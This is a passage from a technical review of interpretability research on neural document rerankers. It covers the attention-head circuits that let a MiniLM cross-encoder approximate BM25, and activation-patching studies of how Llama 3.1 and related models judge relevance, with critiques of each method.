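| 10.7 | 0.80 | 1.98 |
| 10.10 | 0.21 | 1.46 |

The figures clearly support a preference for rare words in three of the heads. Lu and colleagues describe 10.10 as the head that covers the common words, but its correlation with IDF is slightly positive, and a head that concentrated on common words should have a negative correlation. Head 10.10 seems more likely to spread its attention across words mostly regardless of their rarity.

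Heads 8.10 and 9.11 directly affect the scoring heads' value vectors, so they change what those heads copy. In both, every query word attends mainly to one or two of the rarer query words, and the attention correlates with IDF at 0.78 and 0.83. BM25 has no equivalent step, because it scores each query word separately and adds the scores. In MiniLM, by the time [CLS] attends to the position of "average", that position may also hold information about whether "snowfall" matched.

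### The matching heads

The 13 matching heads lie in layers 0 to 8 and send signals to the scoring heads and to the two heads in between. In head 4.9, for example, words attend most strongly to copies of themselves and somewhat less to related words. Averaged over the 13 heads, attention from a query word to a document word correlates with the similarity of their embeddings at 0.50, compared with 0.13 for the other heads.

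That correlation is good evidence of matching but weaker evidence of semantic matching. Two copies of the same word have identical embeddings, so a head that detected only exact repeats would also show a positive correlation. Leaving identical words out of the correlation would distinguish semantic matching from exact matching. The patching results on similar words are more convincing evidence of semantic matching, because the added word in those pairs is not a copy of the query word.

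Lu and colleagues then mean-ablated all 13 heads at once:

| Perturbed documents | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| Extra query word (TFC1) | 5.15 | −4.39 |
| Extra similar word (STMC1) | −2.00 | −4.61 |

For the first group, this means the predicted probability of relevance falls from about 99% to 1%. The model clearly depends on these heads. But the table gives only the perturbed documents' scores, not the gap between them and the baseline documents' scores, so the ablation cannot show that the heads carry the effect of the added word in particular. Removing 13 heads across nine layers may damage any computation, and ablating 13 other heads from the same layers would show how much. The scores before ablation are also puzzling, because a seven-point difference between the two groups is very large if their documents differ only in the last word.

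To find where the matching heads get their input, Lu and colleagues patched from earlier components into those heads on 100 pairs. The direct influence came mainly from the word embeddings, the vectors the model looks up before its first layer, and hardly at all from earlier heads or MLPs. So even matching heads in the middle layers appear to compare words largely by these initial vectors, which don't reflect the surrounding sentence.

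### Saturation and length in attention weights

BM25 also discounts repeated words and long documents. Lu and colleagues looked for both effects in the matching heads by measuring attention while they changed the document. Attention to the query word rose sharply with its first occurrence and then levelled off with further occurrences, which they interpret as term saturation.

Attention would level off in this way even in a head that had learned nothing about saturation. Attention weights must add up to one. Suppose each of $f$ matching words has weight $w$ before this scaling and all other tokens together have weight $R$. The share of attention on the matching words is then

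$$\frac{fw}{fw+R}=\frac{f}{f+R/w}$$

This has the same form as the term-frequency part of BM25, with $R/w$ in place of the constant that controls saturation. If $R/w$ is 1.2, one match receives 45% of the attention, two receive 63% and three receive 71%. Adding irrelevant words increases $R$ and lowers all three shares, much as BM25's length normalisation does.

A transformer could therefore implement two parts of BM25 with almost no extra computation, provided that later layers use the amount of attention as a match count. Any head that attends to matching words will show the levelling-off, so it is not evidence that the model implements those parts of BM25.

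Lu and colleagues' results on document length contradict each other. In the main text of the conference paper, they report that attention to the query word falls as they add irrelevant sentences. The appendix and the first version report that attention rises for all document words, matching or not, while the relevance score falls. If the appendix is right, the model must discount length somewhere other than in these attention weights.

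### IDF in the embedding matrix

The matching heads show how the model could count matches, but BM25 also needs to know how rare each word is. Lu and colleagues looked for this information in the embedding matrix $W_E$, which has one row for each of the 30,522 tokens in the vocabulary. They used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple patterns:

$$W_E=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top},\qquad \sigma_0\ge\sigma_1\ge\dots$$

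Each $v_i$ is a direction in the space of word vectors, $u_i$ gives every token's position along that direction, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the pattern. The strongest pattern assigns each token a single number, $U_0$. In MS MARCO, $U_0$ has a correlation of −0.71 with IDF, so rarer words tend to have lower values.

A correlation of this size means a linear fit on $U_0$ would account for about half of the variation in IDF. The IDF information probably does not come from ranking training alone, since Vast and colleagues cite earlier work that found it in BERT's embeddings too.

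To test whether the model uses these values, Lu and colleagues edited them. Multiplying a token's value by a factor $c$ moves its embedding along $v_0$ and leaves the other patterns unchanged:

$$x_t' = x_t+(c-1)\,\sigma_0\,U_0(t)\,v_0$$

In their example, multiplying a token's value of 0.16 by −10 gives −1.6, which should make the model treat the word as much rarer. They ran the test on artificial documents. For the query "computer science department number", one document was "computer computer computer" and the other was "science science science". Raising the IDF of "computer" this way should raise the first document's score more than the second's, and lowering it should do the opposite.

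Both predictions held over most of the range, with small reversals at some strengths. In head 10.1, attention from [CLS] to the edited word changed in the same direction as the score. This is considerably better evidence than the correlation, because the edit was followed by changes first in the head that supposedly reads the IDF value and then in the score.

The matching heads could respond more strongly even if the model did not treat $U_0$ as a measure of rarity. "Computer" occurs in both the query and the document, and the edit moves both copies in the same direction, which may make them more similar to each other than to the rest of the text. The edits also multiplied values by factors of up to 40, which probably put the embeddings far outside the range the model saw in training. Moving the word's embedding by the same distance in a different direction would be a useful control.

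Lu and colleagues also tested whether match signals and IDF are separate. The matching heads' attention had a correlation of only 0.14 with $U_0$, which suggests that they respond about equally to rare and common words. Patching from the matching heads into the scoring heads' query vectors hardly changed the score. But this second test patched the wrong vectors. How much [CLS] attends to "snowfall" depends on the query vector at [CLS] and the key vector at "snowfall", and any information about the rarity of "snowfall" would be in the key.

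To test a practical use of the edit, they inserted offensive words into documents and selected 17,537 cases in which this clearly raised the score. Lowering the inserted word's IDF put the altered document below the original in 80.4% of these cases. With a very strong edit, by a factor of −1,200, general ranking quality fell by only 1.39%. An edit can control rankings well without showing that the model normally uses the same direction to represent IDF, especially at strengths this far from the original values.

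### Rebuilding the score with a regression

Lu and colleagues tested the complete account by predicting the cross-encoder's scores from the proposed ingredients. For each query word $q_i$, they took $r_i=-U_0(q_i)$ as its rarity. For each matching head $k$, they added up the attention from $q_i$ to all the document's words to obtain a matching score $M_{ik}$. Written out in full, with an intercept omitted, the regression is

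$$\hat s=\sum_i\Big(a_i r_i+\sum_{k=1}^{13}b_{ik}M_{ik}+\sum_{k=1}^{13}c_{ik}\,r_iM_{ik}\Big)$$

The last term multiplies rarity by match strength, as BM25 does. On MS MARCO queries limited to five tokens, the predictions correlated at 0.82 with the model's scores on held-out data, compared with 0.42 for BM25. A further test covered 12 other retrieval datasets, with 278,194 query-document pairs and queries of up to 22 tokens. The candidates were BM25's top ten documents for each query.

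| Measure | Linear model | BM25 | Random features | Cross-encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the cross-encoder's scores, median | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.00 | |
| Rank correlation with the cross-encoder, median | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.00 | |
| NDCG@10, median | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| NDCG@10, mean | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.51 |

A correlation of 0.84 means that the linear model accounts for about 71% of the variation in the scores. The attention of 13 heads and one number per query word are a simple summary of a 12-layer network, but they contain much of the information that determines its score.

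The regression's fit is much weaker evidence that the model combines the information as BM25 does. The regression's inputs come from the cross-encoder's activations, and its coefficients are fitted to the cross-encoder's scores. The full regression has up to 27 coefficients for each query token, or 135 for a five-token query, whereas BM25 has two adjustable constants and uses no information from the model. We should therefore expect the regression to fit far better than BM25, whatever the model computes. Thirteen heads chosen at random would be a more informative comparison than random features, which carry no information about the document.

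The regression also does not isolate the multiplication that distinguishes BM25 from a plain sum of matches. Lu and colleagues compare it with BM25 and random features, but not with a version that leaves out $r_iM_{ik}$. If that version predicted the scores equally well, the result would not support the claim that the model multiplies match strength by IDF. The matching scores are also broad, because they count a query word's attention to every document word, including those that do not match it.

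One set of coefficients did not carry over to the new datasets either. Lu and colleagues pooled the datasets, grouped the queries by length and fitted a new regression for each length, using 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing. The results show that the same kind of formula fits widely different texts, but they do not show that one fixed formula does.

The NDCG@10 comparison makes the linear model look closer to the cross-encoder than it is. Lu and colleagues report 88.4% alignment with the cross-encoder, which is close to the ratio of the two means in the table. By the same calculation, the random features reach 69%, because every method reorders the same ten documents and even a random order retains much of the score. The linear model achieves 63% of the cross-encoder's improvement over random features when calculated from the means, and 52% when calculated from the medians.

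BM25 shows the limits of this measure even more clearly. Its mean NDCG@10 is higher than the cross-encoder's, but its scores correlate with the cross-encoder's at only 0.46. Two methods can rank about equally well while ordering documents quite differently, so similar ranking quality is weak evidence that they share a mechanism.

### How far the comparison with BM25 goes

There is strong evidence that MiniLM matches words through a set of attention heads, gathers the results at the query words, and gives rare words more influence on [CLS]. The evidence is weaker for saturation and for multiplying matches by IDF, and contradictory for length. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that other word-counting formulas, such as query likelihood, use similar components and that the model may implement those as well.

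No formula based on counts alone can account for everything cross-encoders do. In MacAvaney and colleagues' tests, for example, two other cross-encoders gave lower scores to shuffled text. Lu and colleagues' pairs would not reveal sensitivity to word order, because the documents in each pair differ only by a word added to the end.

Lu and colleagues also left the MLPs out of the search, although an MLP could transform a match signal before it reaches the next layer. They name the missing MLPs, the network's non-linearity and knowledge from pretraining as possible reasons why the regression does not fully fit the scores.

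### The same model studied with other methods

Vast and colleagues studied three BERT-type cross-encoders without using edited document pairs. The models were MiniLM (12 layers, 33 million parameters), MonoBERT-base (12 layers) and MonoBERT-large (24 layers, 340 million parameters). Their MiniLM is almost certainly the one Lu and colleagues used, since the published checkpoint names, ms-marco-MiniLM-L12-v2 and ms-marco-MiniLM-L-12-v2, differ only by a hyphen.

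Each model ranked documents for 226 queries from TREC Deep Learning 2019 to 2022, which resemble the training data. Each also ranked documents for queries from six other collections, which include financial, biomedical and news texts. Vast and colleagues combined three methods.

Neuron integrated gradients estimate how much each component contributes to the prediction. The researcher replaces part of the input with padding and gradually changes it back into the real text. For a component with activation $y$, the contribution is

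$$\text{NIG}(y)=\int_0^1\frac{\partial P}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial t}\,dt$$

Here $P$ is the model's prediction, and $t$ runs from 0 for the padded input to 1 for the real one. A component's contribution is large if the component changes at points on the path where the prediction is sensitive to it. This method adds up gradients along the whole path, whereas attribution patching uses the gradient at a single point and can miss a component if the curve is flat there. Vast and colleagues applied the method to the difference between a relevant and a non-relevant passage, to pick out components that help the model tell them apart.

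The information bottleneck method learns which transfers of information the model does not need. It masks as much attention between parts of the input as possible while keeping the predictions close to the original. For MiniLM on the 2019 queries, masking lowered NDCG@10 from 0.74 to 0.71, and the losses were not statistically significant on any dataset.

Each ablation zeroed the attention from one part of the input to another, from the first layer up to a chosen one, and measured how much ranking quality remained.

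Eight of the ten MiniLM heads with the highest gradient scores are among the 13 matching heads that Lu and colleagues found: 4.9, 1.7, 2.1, 5.7, 7.9, 6.5, 5.9 and 3.1. The model has 144 heads, so a random selection of ten would contain about one of the 13. This overlap strongly supports the importance of those heads, because path patching measured the response to one added word, while the gradient method compared whole passages from many collections.

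Both studies also found the same sequence of steps in MiniLM. Vast and colleagues observed information moving between query and document in the early and middle layers, then towards the query words in layers 8 and 9, and finally from the query words to [CLS] in the last few layers. Lu and colleagues found heads 8.10 and 9.11 acting among the query words, followed by the scoring heads in layer 10. When Vast and colleagues blocked [CLS] from receiving information from any token, ranking quality fell only once the block extended to the last few layers.

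The two accounts differ on semantic matching. Vast and colleagues measured how much a head attends to identical words when a passage is relevant. Heads 4.9 and 7.9 mostly match identical words. Head 9.2 concentrates on a few non-identical words, which suggests semantic matching. In all three models, semantic-matching heads tend to be in later layers, after the model has combined each word with its context. Lu and colleagues' circuit does not contain head 9.2, and its matching heads work mainly from context-free embeddings.

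The choice of documents could explain this. A similar word alone at the end of a document has little context, so it mainly tests the similarity of dictionary vectors. A relevant passage can instead express the same idea in a full sentence, which gives a head like 9.2 something to match. The semantic part of the MiniLM circuit is therefore probably incomplete.

### Signals of non-relevance

Vast and colleagues also found signs that MiniLM tends to predict relevance unless it detects evidence against it. For one query and an unrelated document, they blocked all attention except from [CLS] to itself and varied the strength of that connection from 0 to 1. MiniLM's predicted probability of relevance rose with the strength, with a correlation of 0.92. The correlation was 0.73 for MonoBERT-base, where the rise was not steady, and 0.14 for MonoBERT-large.

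This experiment alone is weak evidence because it used only one query-document pair, and blocking every other connection put the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use. It shows what MiniLM outputs when nothing from the query or document reaches [CLS], which may not be the baseline from which it scores a real document.

The attention patterns also support the idea. Heads 3.8 and 9.9 attend more strongly between query and document when the passage is not relevant, on both familiar and unfamiliar collections. In heads 9.10 and 10.11, the query's attention to the document follows the same pattern. A next step would be to ablate these four heads and see whether non-relevant passages score higher.

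None of the four belongs to Lu and colleagues' circuit, but the two findings are compatible. Adding "snowfall" could raise the score by supplying evidence of relevance or by weakening a signal that the document is off-topic, and we can't tell which from the score alone. The documents in Lu and colleagues' pairs came from the top 100 results for each query, so most were probably related to it and gave a head that detects unrelated text little to respond to. The fall to a strongly negative score after they ablated the matching heads also fits either explanation, because the missing matches may have caused later heads to signal that the document was off-topic.

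The ablation method also has a flaw. Even when [CLS] could attend only to itself in every layer, MiniLM kept about 80% of its ranking quality, which should be impossible if no information about the document reached [CLS]. Vast and colleagues attribute this leak to deleting the other attention weights after the model had scaled all the weights to add up to one. If [CLS]'s attention weight on itself was 0.5 for one document and 0.25 for another, those values remained after the deletion and still distinguished the two documents. The experiment with a varied connection avoids this problem because the researchers set the weight themselves.

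### Differences between cross-encoders

All three models have heads that match query words with document words, and all move information to [CLS] late. Vast and colleagues therefore think this broad sequence is common to BERT-type cross-encoders. But the details differ enough that one cannot assume MiniLM's circuit exists in a larger model.

MiniLM appears to process match signals at the query and document words before sending the result to [CLS], which takes one to three layers. MonoBERT-large sends less processed signals from both the query and the document, then processes them further at [CLS] over several layers. MonoBERT-base combines the two approaches. Vast and colleagues applied each model's final output network to the [CLS] vector from every earlier layer. The predictions for relevant and non-relevant passages were similar up to layer 7 in MiniLM and layer 18 in MonoBERT-large, but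 separated from about layer 3 in MonoBERT-base. The output network is trained on final-layer vectors, so an early vector could contain relevance information in a form that the network cannot use.

The models also respond differently to passages that share words with the query without being relevant. In MonoBERT-large, heads 11.13 and 15.13 clearly separated relevant passages from random ones, but no longer stood out when the non-relevant passages came from BM25's results. MiniLM's heads 4.9 and 7.9 were more robust. Across unfamiliar collections, MiniLM relied on largely the same components, while the most important components of both MonoBERT models changed.

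We cannot tell from three models whether size or training causes these differences. MonoBERT-base has the same depth as MiniLM and the same pretraining method as MonoBERT-large, which helps separate these causes, but the models were also fine-tuned for ranking with different objectives. MiniLM was pretrained to imitate a larger model's attention patterns, and Vast and colleagues suggest that this made its own patterns more consistent. If so, Lu and colleagues may have chosen a cross-encoder whose circuit is unusually easy to trace.

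## Language models that judge relevance

Llama 3.1 8B has about 240 times as many parameters as the MiniLM cross-encoder and, when prompted to judge a document, answers in text instead of outputting a score. Its patching results are harder to interpret because the model has to assess the document, follow an instruction and produce an answer, and a component that changes the answer could contribute to any of these.

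### Turning "yes" and "no" into a ranking

A pointwise prompt contains one document, the query and a question such as "Does the document answer the query?" The reranker takes the model's logits $\ell$ for "yes" and "no" and uses the relative probability of "yes" as the document's score:

$$P(\text{yes})=\frac{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}}+e^{\ell_{\text{no}}}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell_{\text{yes}}-\ell_{\text{no}})}}$$

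Here are invented logits for the two snowfall documents and a third, document C, "New York winters are often snowy."

| Document | Logit of "yes" | Logit of "no" | Difference | P(yes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21.0 | 18.0 | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| C | 20.2 | 19.0 | 1.2 | 0.77 |
| B | 17.5 | 19.5 | −2.0 | 0.12 |

The model would answer "yes" for both A and C, but A still ranks first by score. Sorting by the logit difference gives the same order as sorting by the probability, so a patching study that measures this difference also measures the ranking score. Some rerankers trained for the task, such as Qwen3-Reranker, work the same way, according to *System One models Are Not Better Rerankers* (2026).

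A pairwise prompt contains two documents and asks whether the first is more relevant than the second. The reranker then uses a sorting or sampling algorithm to combine the results into a ranking, as *MemRerank* (2026) describes. Pointwise ranking of 20 documents takes 20 prompts, while comparing every pair takes 190, or 380 if the reranker compares each pair in both orders to cancel out a preference for one position.

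### Three stages in Llama 3.1

Liu and colleagues applied activation patching to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using both types of prompt. For the pointwise prompt, they copied activations from the run with the relevant passage into the run with the non-relevant one. For the pairwise prompt, both runs contained the same two passages, but the relevant one came first in the source run and second in the receiving run, so the expected answer changed from "yes" to "no".

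They patched each layer's attention output and MLP output separately at the document, the query, the instruction and the last token. The positions with large effects moved towards the end of the prompt in later layers:

| Layers | Positions with large effects | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Document and query | Extract information from the texts |
| Middle | Instruction | Relate that information to the task |
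| From 15 onwards | Last token | Produce the answer |

Patching the MLP output in layer 0 at the document positions had an effect of 0.64 for pairwise prompts. Patching the attention output at the last token had its largest effect in layer 15 for both prompt types, reaching 0.35 for pointwise prompts.

The value of 0.64 is weak evidence about how the model judges relevance. In layer 0, the MLP receives the word's own vector plus what one layer of attention has added, so its output mostly encodes which word is at that position. Copying this output at every document position therefore gives the later layers much of the information they would get from the other text, and swapping the text itself would close the entire gap. The effect can stay below 1 because the receiving run's original word vectors remain in the residual stream. Liu and colleagues conjecture that early MLPs store semantic information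 about the documents, but the result would be much the same if the MLP only re-encoded the words.

The end of the route is also guaranteed, since the model computes its answer from the last token. The middle stage is more informative, because the model could have moved all the information about the documents directly to the last token. Patching the instruction positions had a significant effect even though the instruction is identical in both runs, so the instruction tokens must pick up information about the documents.

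To compare the two types of prompt, Liu and colleagues ranked the layers by their effects for each type and measured the agreement between the rankings with rank-biased overlap. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and averages, over values of $d$, the share of layers that appear in the top $d$ places of both rankings, with more weight on small $d$. For attention, the overlap exceeded 0.5 everywhere except at the document positions. For MLPs, it approached 0.8 at the last token and was lower elsewhere. They concluded that the model has a universal mechanism for assessing relevance.

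An overlap just above 0.5 is weak support for that. With their weighting, $p=0.7$, two rankings that agree on the top layer and on nothing else reach

$$(1-p)\sum_{d\ge 1}p^{\,d-1}\cdot\frac{1}{d}\approx 0.52$$

They suggest that the low values for MLPs come from disagreements near the bottom of the rankings. But the top five ranks carry about 94% of the weight, so the disagreements must be mostly about the layers with the biggest effects.

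The results by layer were similar for 100 queries from Natural Questions, another question-answering collection. Liu and colleagues also repeated this part of the study on MS MARCO with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. Both models showed the same progression through the prompt. One difference from Llama was that layer 0's attention output, as well as its MLP output, had a large effect at the document positions. These checks covered only whole attention and MLP outputs, so the findings about individual heads, and the ablations based on them, come from Llama alone.

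### Heads at the last token and at the query

When Liu and colleagues patched Llama's heads one at a time at the last token, most had almost no effect, but two stood out, 15.4 and 31.1 (L15H4 and L31H1 in their notation). To see what these heads contribute, Liu and colleagues multiplied each head's output by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into logits. For 31.1, "yes" or "no" consistently received the highest logit. For 15.4, the highest-scoring tokens looked fairly random, and the paper suggests that later layers have to process this head's output before it becomes an answer. This is plausible because 31.1 is in the last layer and 15.4 is halfway through the network.

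Neither result shows where the model compares the query with the document, so the researchers patched the attention heads at the query positions. Heads 8.11, 10.1 and 10.2 were among the most prominent, but even the strongest effects were only around 0.1. The researchers then copied only the attention weights from query tokens to document tokens. Across heads, the effects of the two patches correlated at 0.65 for pointwise prompts and 0.82 for pairwise ones, which they took as a sign that these heads model the interaction between query and document.

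The attention patch is hard to interpret, however, because it copies weights position by position between different texts. Suppose the third word is "snowfall" in the relevant passage and "tickets" in the other. If a query token attends strongly to "snowfall" in the source run, the patch makes it attend strongly to "tickets" in the receiving run, which then has the attention pattern of a match without the matching word. The patch might still transfer other information, such as how much the query attends to the document overall, but it cannot show that the head matches words.

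Liu and colleagues also measured the interaction without patching. For each query token $i$, they took the highest attention weight $A_{ik}$ on any document token $k$, added these values up, and subtracted the total for the non-relevant passage from that for the relevant one:

$$S=\sum_{i}\max_{k}A_{ik}^{\text{relevant}}-\sum_{i}\max_{k}A_{ik}^{\text{non-relevant}}$$

Across all heads, this score was only loosely related to the patching effects, but heads 8.11 and 10.2 scored high on both, so they are the best candidates for heads that respond to a match.

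Liu and colleagues give two possible reasons for the small effects. First, the query's words are the same in both runs, so the activations there may differ little. This can't fully explain the effects, since the instruction's words are the same too. Second, relevance may depend on many components working together, which would limit each head's influence. Work on rerankers that score documents directly from attention weights fits this second reason. Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, found that fewer than 1% of heads, concentrated in the middle layers, account for most of such a reranker's performance. *Where Relevance Emerges* (2026) examines how the relevance signal varies between layers. A head's attention can therefore contain good information about relevance even if changing that head barely affects a prompted model's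 answer.

### Ablating 80 of 1,024 heads

Liu and colleagues selected the 20 heads with the largest effects at each of the four groups of positions, 80 in total, and mean-ablated them throughout the prompt. They tested the model on 200 relevance judgments, half of them with relevant documents, and on reranking BM25's top 20 documents for the 2019 TREC Deep Learning queries. F1 combines the share of relevant documents the model finds with the share of its "yes" answers that are correct, and random guessing scores about 0.5 on these judgments. BM25's original order has an NDCG@10 of 0.51.

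| Ablated heads | F1, pointwise | F1, pairwise | NDCG@10, pointwise | NDCG@10, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 80 random heads | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Top 20 at the document | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Top 20 at the query | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Top 20 at the instruction | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Top 20 at the last token | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
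| All 80 selected heads | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

Ablating the selected heads, which make up less than a tenth of the total, reduces the accuracy of the yes-or-no answers to chance and removes nearly all of the improvement over BM25. Ablating 80 random heads does little damage, so the model depends on the selected ones for this task.

In the last-token results, the pointwise answers are close to random without those 20 heads, but the ranking still keeps almost half of its improvement over BM25. F1 depends on whether the logit difference is above or below zero, whereas ranking depends only on the order of the differences. If an ablation lowered the difference by 4 for every document in the snowfall example, the model would answer "no" to all three and still rank them A, C, B. Part of the drop in F1 may therefore come from damage to how the model chooses between "yes" and "no" rather than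 from lost information about relevance.

Ablating the 20 heads selected at the document positions has hardly more effect than ablating random ones. Liu and colleagues attribute this to backup components, which can take over when others fail. Another reason is that the largest effect at those positions came from an MLP, and the ablation left all the MLPs intact.

Random heads are also a weak baseline. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, identified circuits of attention heads and MLPs for six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five language models. For most tasks, ablating the circuit hurt performance more than ablating randomly chosen components. But ablating another task's circuit hurt performance almost as much as ablating the task's own. The average difference was 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points of accuracy, depending on how they identified the circuits.

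Those circuits consisted largely of MLPs, so the result may not carry over fully to a set of 80 heads. Still, it suggests a better control for relevance. A researcher could select 80 heads in the same way for an unrelated question, such as whether a review is positive, and ablate them during reranking. If this worsened the ranking as much as ablating the original 80 did, the heads would be important to answering questions in general.

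### Relevance or just "yes"

Because Liu and colleagues always patched from a "yes" run into a "no" run, relevance and the answer change together in all their pairs. A component that represents only the "yes" or "no" answer will therefore have a large effect, even if it would do the same for a question unrelated to relevance, such as "Is Paris in France?"

Their own pilot experiments provide some evidence of this. When they told the model to answer "document A" or "document B", the results for the earlier layers stayed largely the same, but those for the last token in the later layers changed considerably. The late components seem to depend on the form of the answer, which agrees with Liu and colleagues' view that a few heads in the later layers control the output format.

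Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, studied how models choose the answer letter in multiple-choice questions, separately from the knowledge the questions require. They patched between two versions of the same question that differed only in whether the correct option was A or B. They tested three models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on exam questions, sentence completion and a simple task of copying a colour from the prompt. In each model, largely the same layers promoted the correct letter across all three tasks. The letter choice depended mainly on attention at the last token in one to three layers. In Olmo 7B, a single head in layer 24 was responsible for most of this effect.

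Llama thus has components that select an answer letter regardless of the subject, but Wiegreffe and colleagues did not test "yes" and "no". Reversing the question would test directly whether heads 15.4 and 31.1 carry relevance or the answer. Suppose the receiving prompt contains a non-relevant document and asks whether it is irrelevant to the query, so the right answer is "yes". The researcher copies a head's output from an ordinary prompt with a relevant document, where the answer is also "yes". The patch should change little if the head carries the answer, but should push the model towards "no" if the head carries relevance.

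Researchers could also patch a language model that judges relevance with a scoring layer instead of an answer word, such as the rankers that Chowdhury and colleagues probed. Components that matter both in such a ranker and in the prompted version of the same model are less likely to be specific to producing the word "yes".

Neither test would reveal which property of a passage the model uses, because whole passages differ in many ways. The pairwise prompt has the same problem even though its two runs contain the same passages, because the patch only shows that something made the model prefer the first one. To narrow this down, a researcher would have to repeat the head experiments with smaller edits, such as removing only the sentence that contains the answer.

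### Changing the role instead of the document

Ranking prompts often begin by giving the model a role, such as an intelligent assistant that ranks passages. *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers* varied this role while keeping the query and document fixed. Its template for describing a search assistant has slots for an adjective, a modal verb and an adverb. A positive role might describe a "capable" assistant that ranks passages "accurately", while a negative role might use "unreliable" and "wrongly". Ten adjectives, three modal verbs and ten adverbs give 300 positive and 300 negative roles, all with the same number of tokens.

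The wording of the role in the prompt made a large difference. On the 2019 TREC Deep Learning queries, NDCG@10 ranged from 0.094 to 0.555 with negative roles and varied less with positive roles. In pointwise ranking, positive roles did better than no role and negative roles did worse. In pairwise ranking, the two groups overlapped, and some negative roles beat the prompt without a role. A score as low as 0.094 suggests that the model was placing relevant documents near the bottom, which it could do only if it still recognised them.

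The researchers patched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by copying activations from its run with a positive role into its run with a negative role. They used ten pairs of roles on 100 prompts, half with relevant documents and half with irrelevant ones. In the residual stream, the effect began at the role tokens in the early layers, was moderate at the instruction in the middle layers, and moved to the last token in the later layers. Patching the document or query positions had almost no effect.

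The lack of an effect at the document tokens is informative because the role comes at the start of the prompt, where every later token can attend to it. The document tokens could have taken in information about the role but apparently did not. The researchers also tried placing the role after the document and query, just before the instruction. In that order, the role cannot affect the document tokens, because tokens in a decoder cannot attend to later text.

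Individual heads had small effects:

| Patched position | Head | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Role | 3.24 | 0.056 |
| Instruction | 11.15 | 0.046 |
| Instruction | 13.23 | 0.038 |
| Last token | 14.24 | 0.124 |
| Last token | 13.23 | 0.091 |

Yet ablating even one of the selected heads could change performance considerably, especially with negative roles. The heads selected at the last token generally mattered most. The two results are compatible, because ablation also removes the head's information about the document, which is the same in both runs of a patching pair. The ablations therefore confirm that the heads are important, but not that they specialise in roles.

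Among the role's words, the adverb had by far the largest effect, followed by the adjective, while the modal verb had very little. "Wrongly" is practically an instruction to give the wrong answer, and the researchers expected negative roles to turn "yes" into "no" for relevant documents. The heads may therefore carry information about whether to answer correctly, which is separate from the judgment of relevance.

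The overall route was similar on Natural Questions and in the same versions of Mistral and Qwen that Liu and colleagues used, but the timing varied. In Qwen, the role's effect began to move to the last token only around layer 20.

### The same layers when rating summaries

Patching also helps show whether the step around layer 15 is specific to relevance. In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) studied two language models trained to rate texts, Themis (built on Llama 3 8B) and Prometheus (built on Mistral 7B). They had GPT-4o insert a single error, such as a wrong name, number or tense, into a news summary. They kept only the pairs of clean and altered summaries in which the error changed the model's 1-to-5 rating, then copied activations from the clean run into the run with the error.

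In Themis, patching attention at the last token had an effect mainly in layers 13 to 15, whatever the type of error. The MLPs in later layers then turned this signal into a rating. Patching attention had an effect in much the same layers in untuned Llama 3 8B, so training the model as a judge did not create this pattern. The training mainly reduced the influence of earlier MLPs at the last token and made the rating emerge at layer 26 instead of 28.

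Three different changes thus reach the last token at about the same depth in closely related models: a relevant document in layer 15, a positive role in layers 13 and 14, and an error in a summary in layers 13 to 15. The simplest explanation is that, in these layers, Llama's attention gathers whatever determines its answer. An effect in layer 15 is therefore not by itself evidence of a mechanism specific to relevance. Some heads could still specialise, since the studies found different ones: Liu and colleagues found 15.4, and the role-play study found 14.24 and 13.23.

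### When the model has memorised the documents

Some language models rank documents without reading them at query time. In generative retrieval, developers train a model to output the identifier of a relevant document for a query, so the model must store information about the whole collection in its weights. Adding "snowfall" to document A would not change its score until somebody retrained the model, so a researcher cannot use the usual pairs of edited documents.

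Reusch and Belinkov (2025), in *Reverse-Engineering the Retrieval Process in GenIR Models*, replaced parts of the model and measured whether the right document still ranked first. They trained versions of T5-large, whose encoder reads the query and whose decoder produces the output. Each document's identifier was a single new token, so one run of the decoder gave every document a logit, which ranked the entire collection.

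First they looked for where the model stores the documents. They trained four models, each without ten of the documents, then combined their encoders with the decoder of a model trained on all the documents. The combined models ranked seven or eight of the ten missing documents first. Even with the original T5 encoder, which had no retrieval training, most of the relevant documents still ranked first. The encoder therefore does not need to know the documents, and most of that knowledge must be in the decoder.

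They then divided the decoder's 24 layers into three stages and replaced one type of component throughout a stage. Cross-attention brings information from the encoder into the decoder. The table gives the percentage of queries for which the right document lost first place, in a model trained on about 10,000 documents.

| Component | Replacement | Layers 0–6 | Layers 7–17 | Layers 18–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
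| MLPs | Zero | 92.9 | 7.8 | 96.7 |
| MLPs | Average output | 0.8 | 5.6 | 48.2 |
| MLPs | Output of the original T5 | 5.3 | 7.1 | 74.5 |
| Cross-attention | Zero | 4.3 | 21.7 | 39.7 |
| Cross-attention | Average output | 4.6 | 20.5 | 42.9 |
| Cross-attention | Output of the original T5 | 7.6 | 17.9 | 34.1 |

Zero ablation can be misleading. Setting the early MLPs' output to zero disrupts almost every query, but replacing it with an average disrupts less than 1%. These MLPs supply something the later layers need, and it is the same for every query. Reusch and Belinkov found that it prepares the decoder for cross-attention, which brings in the query, mostly as related words. For a question about a football championship, one head's output was closest to "football", "soccer" and "NFL". The late MLPs use this information to raise the logits of matching documents. The large drop when they behave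 like the original T5 is expected, because that model was never trained on document identifiers.

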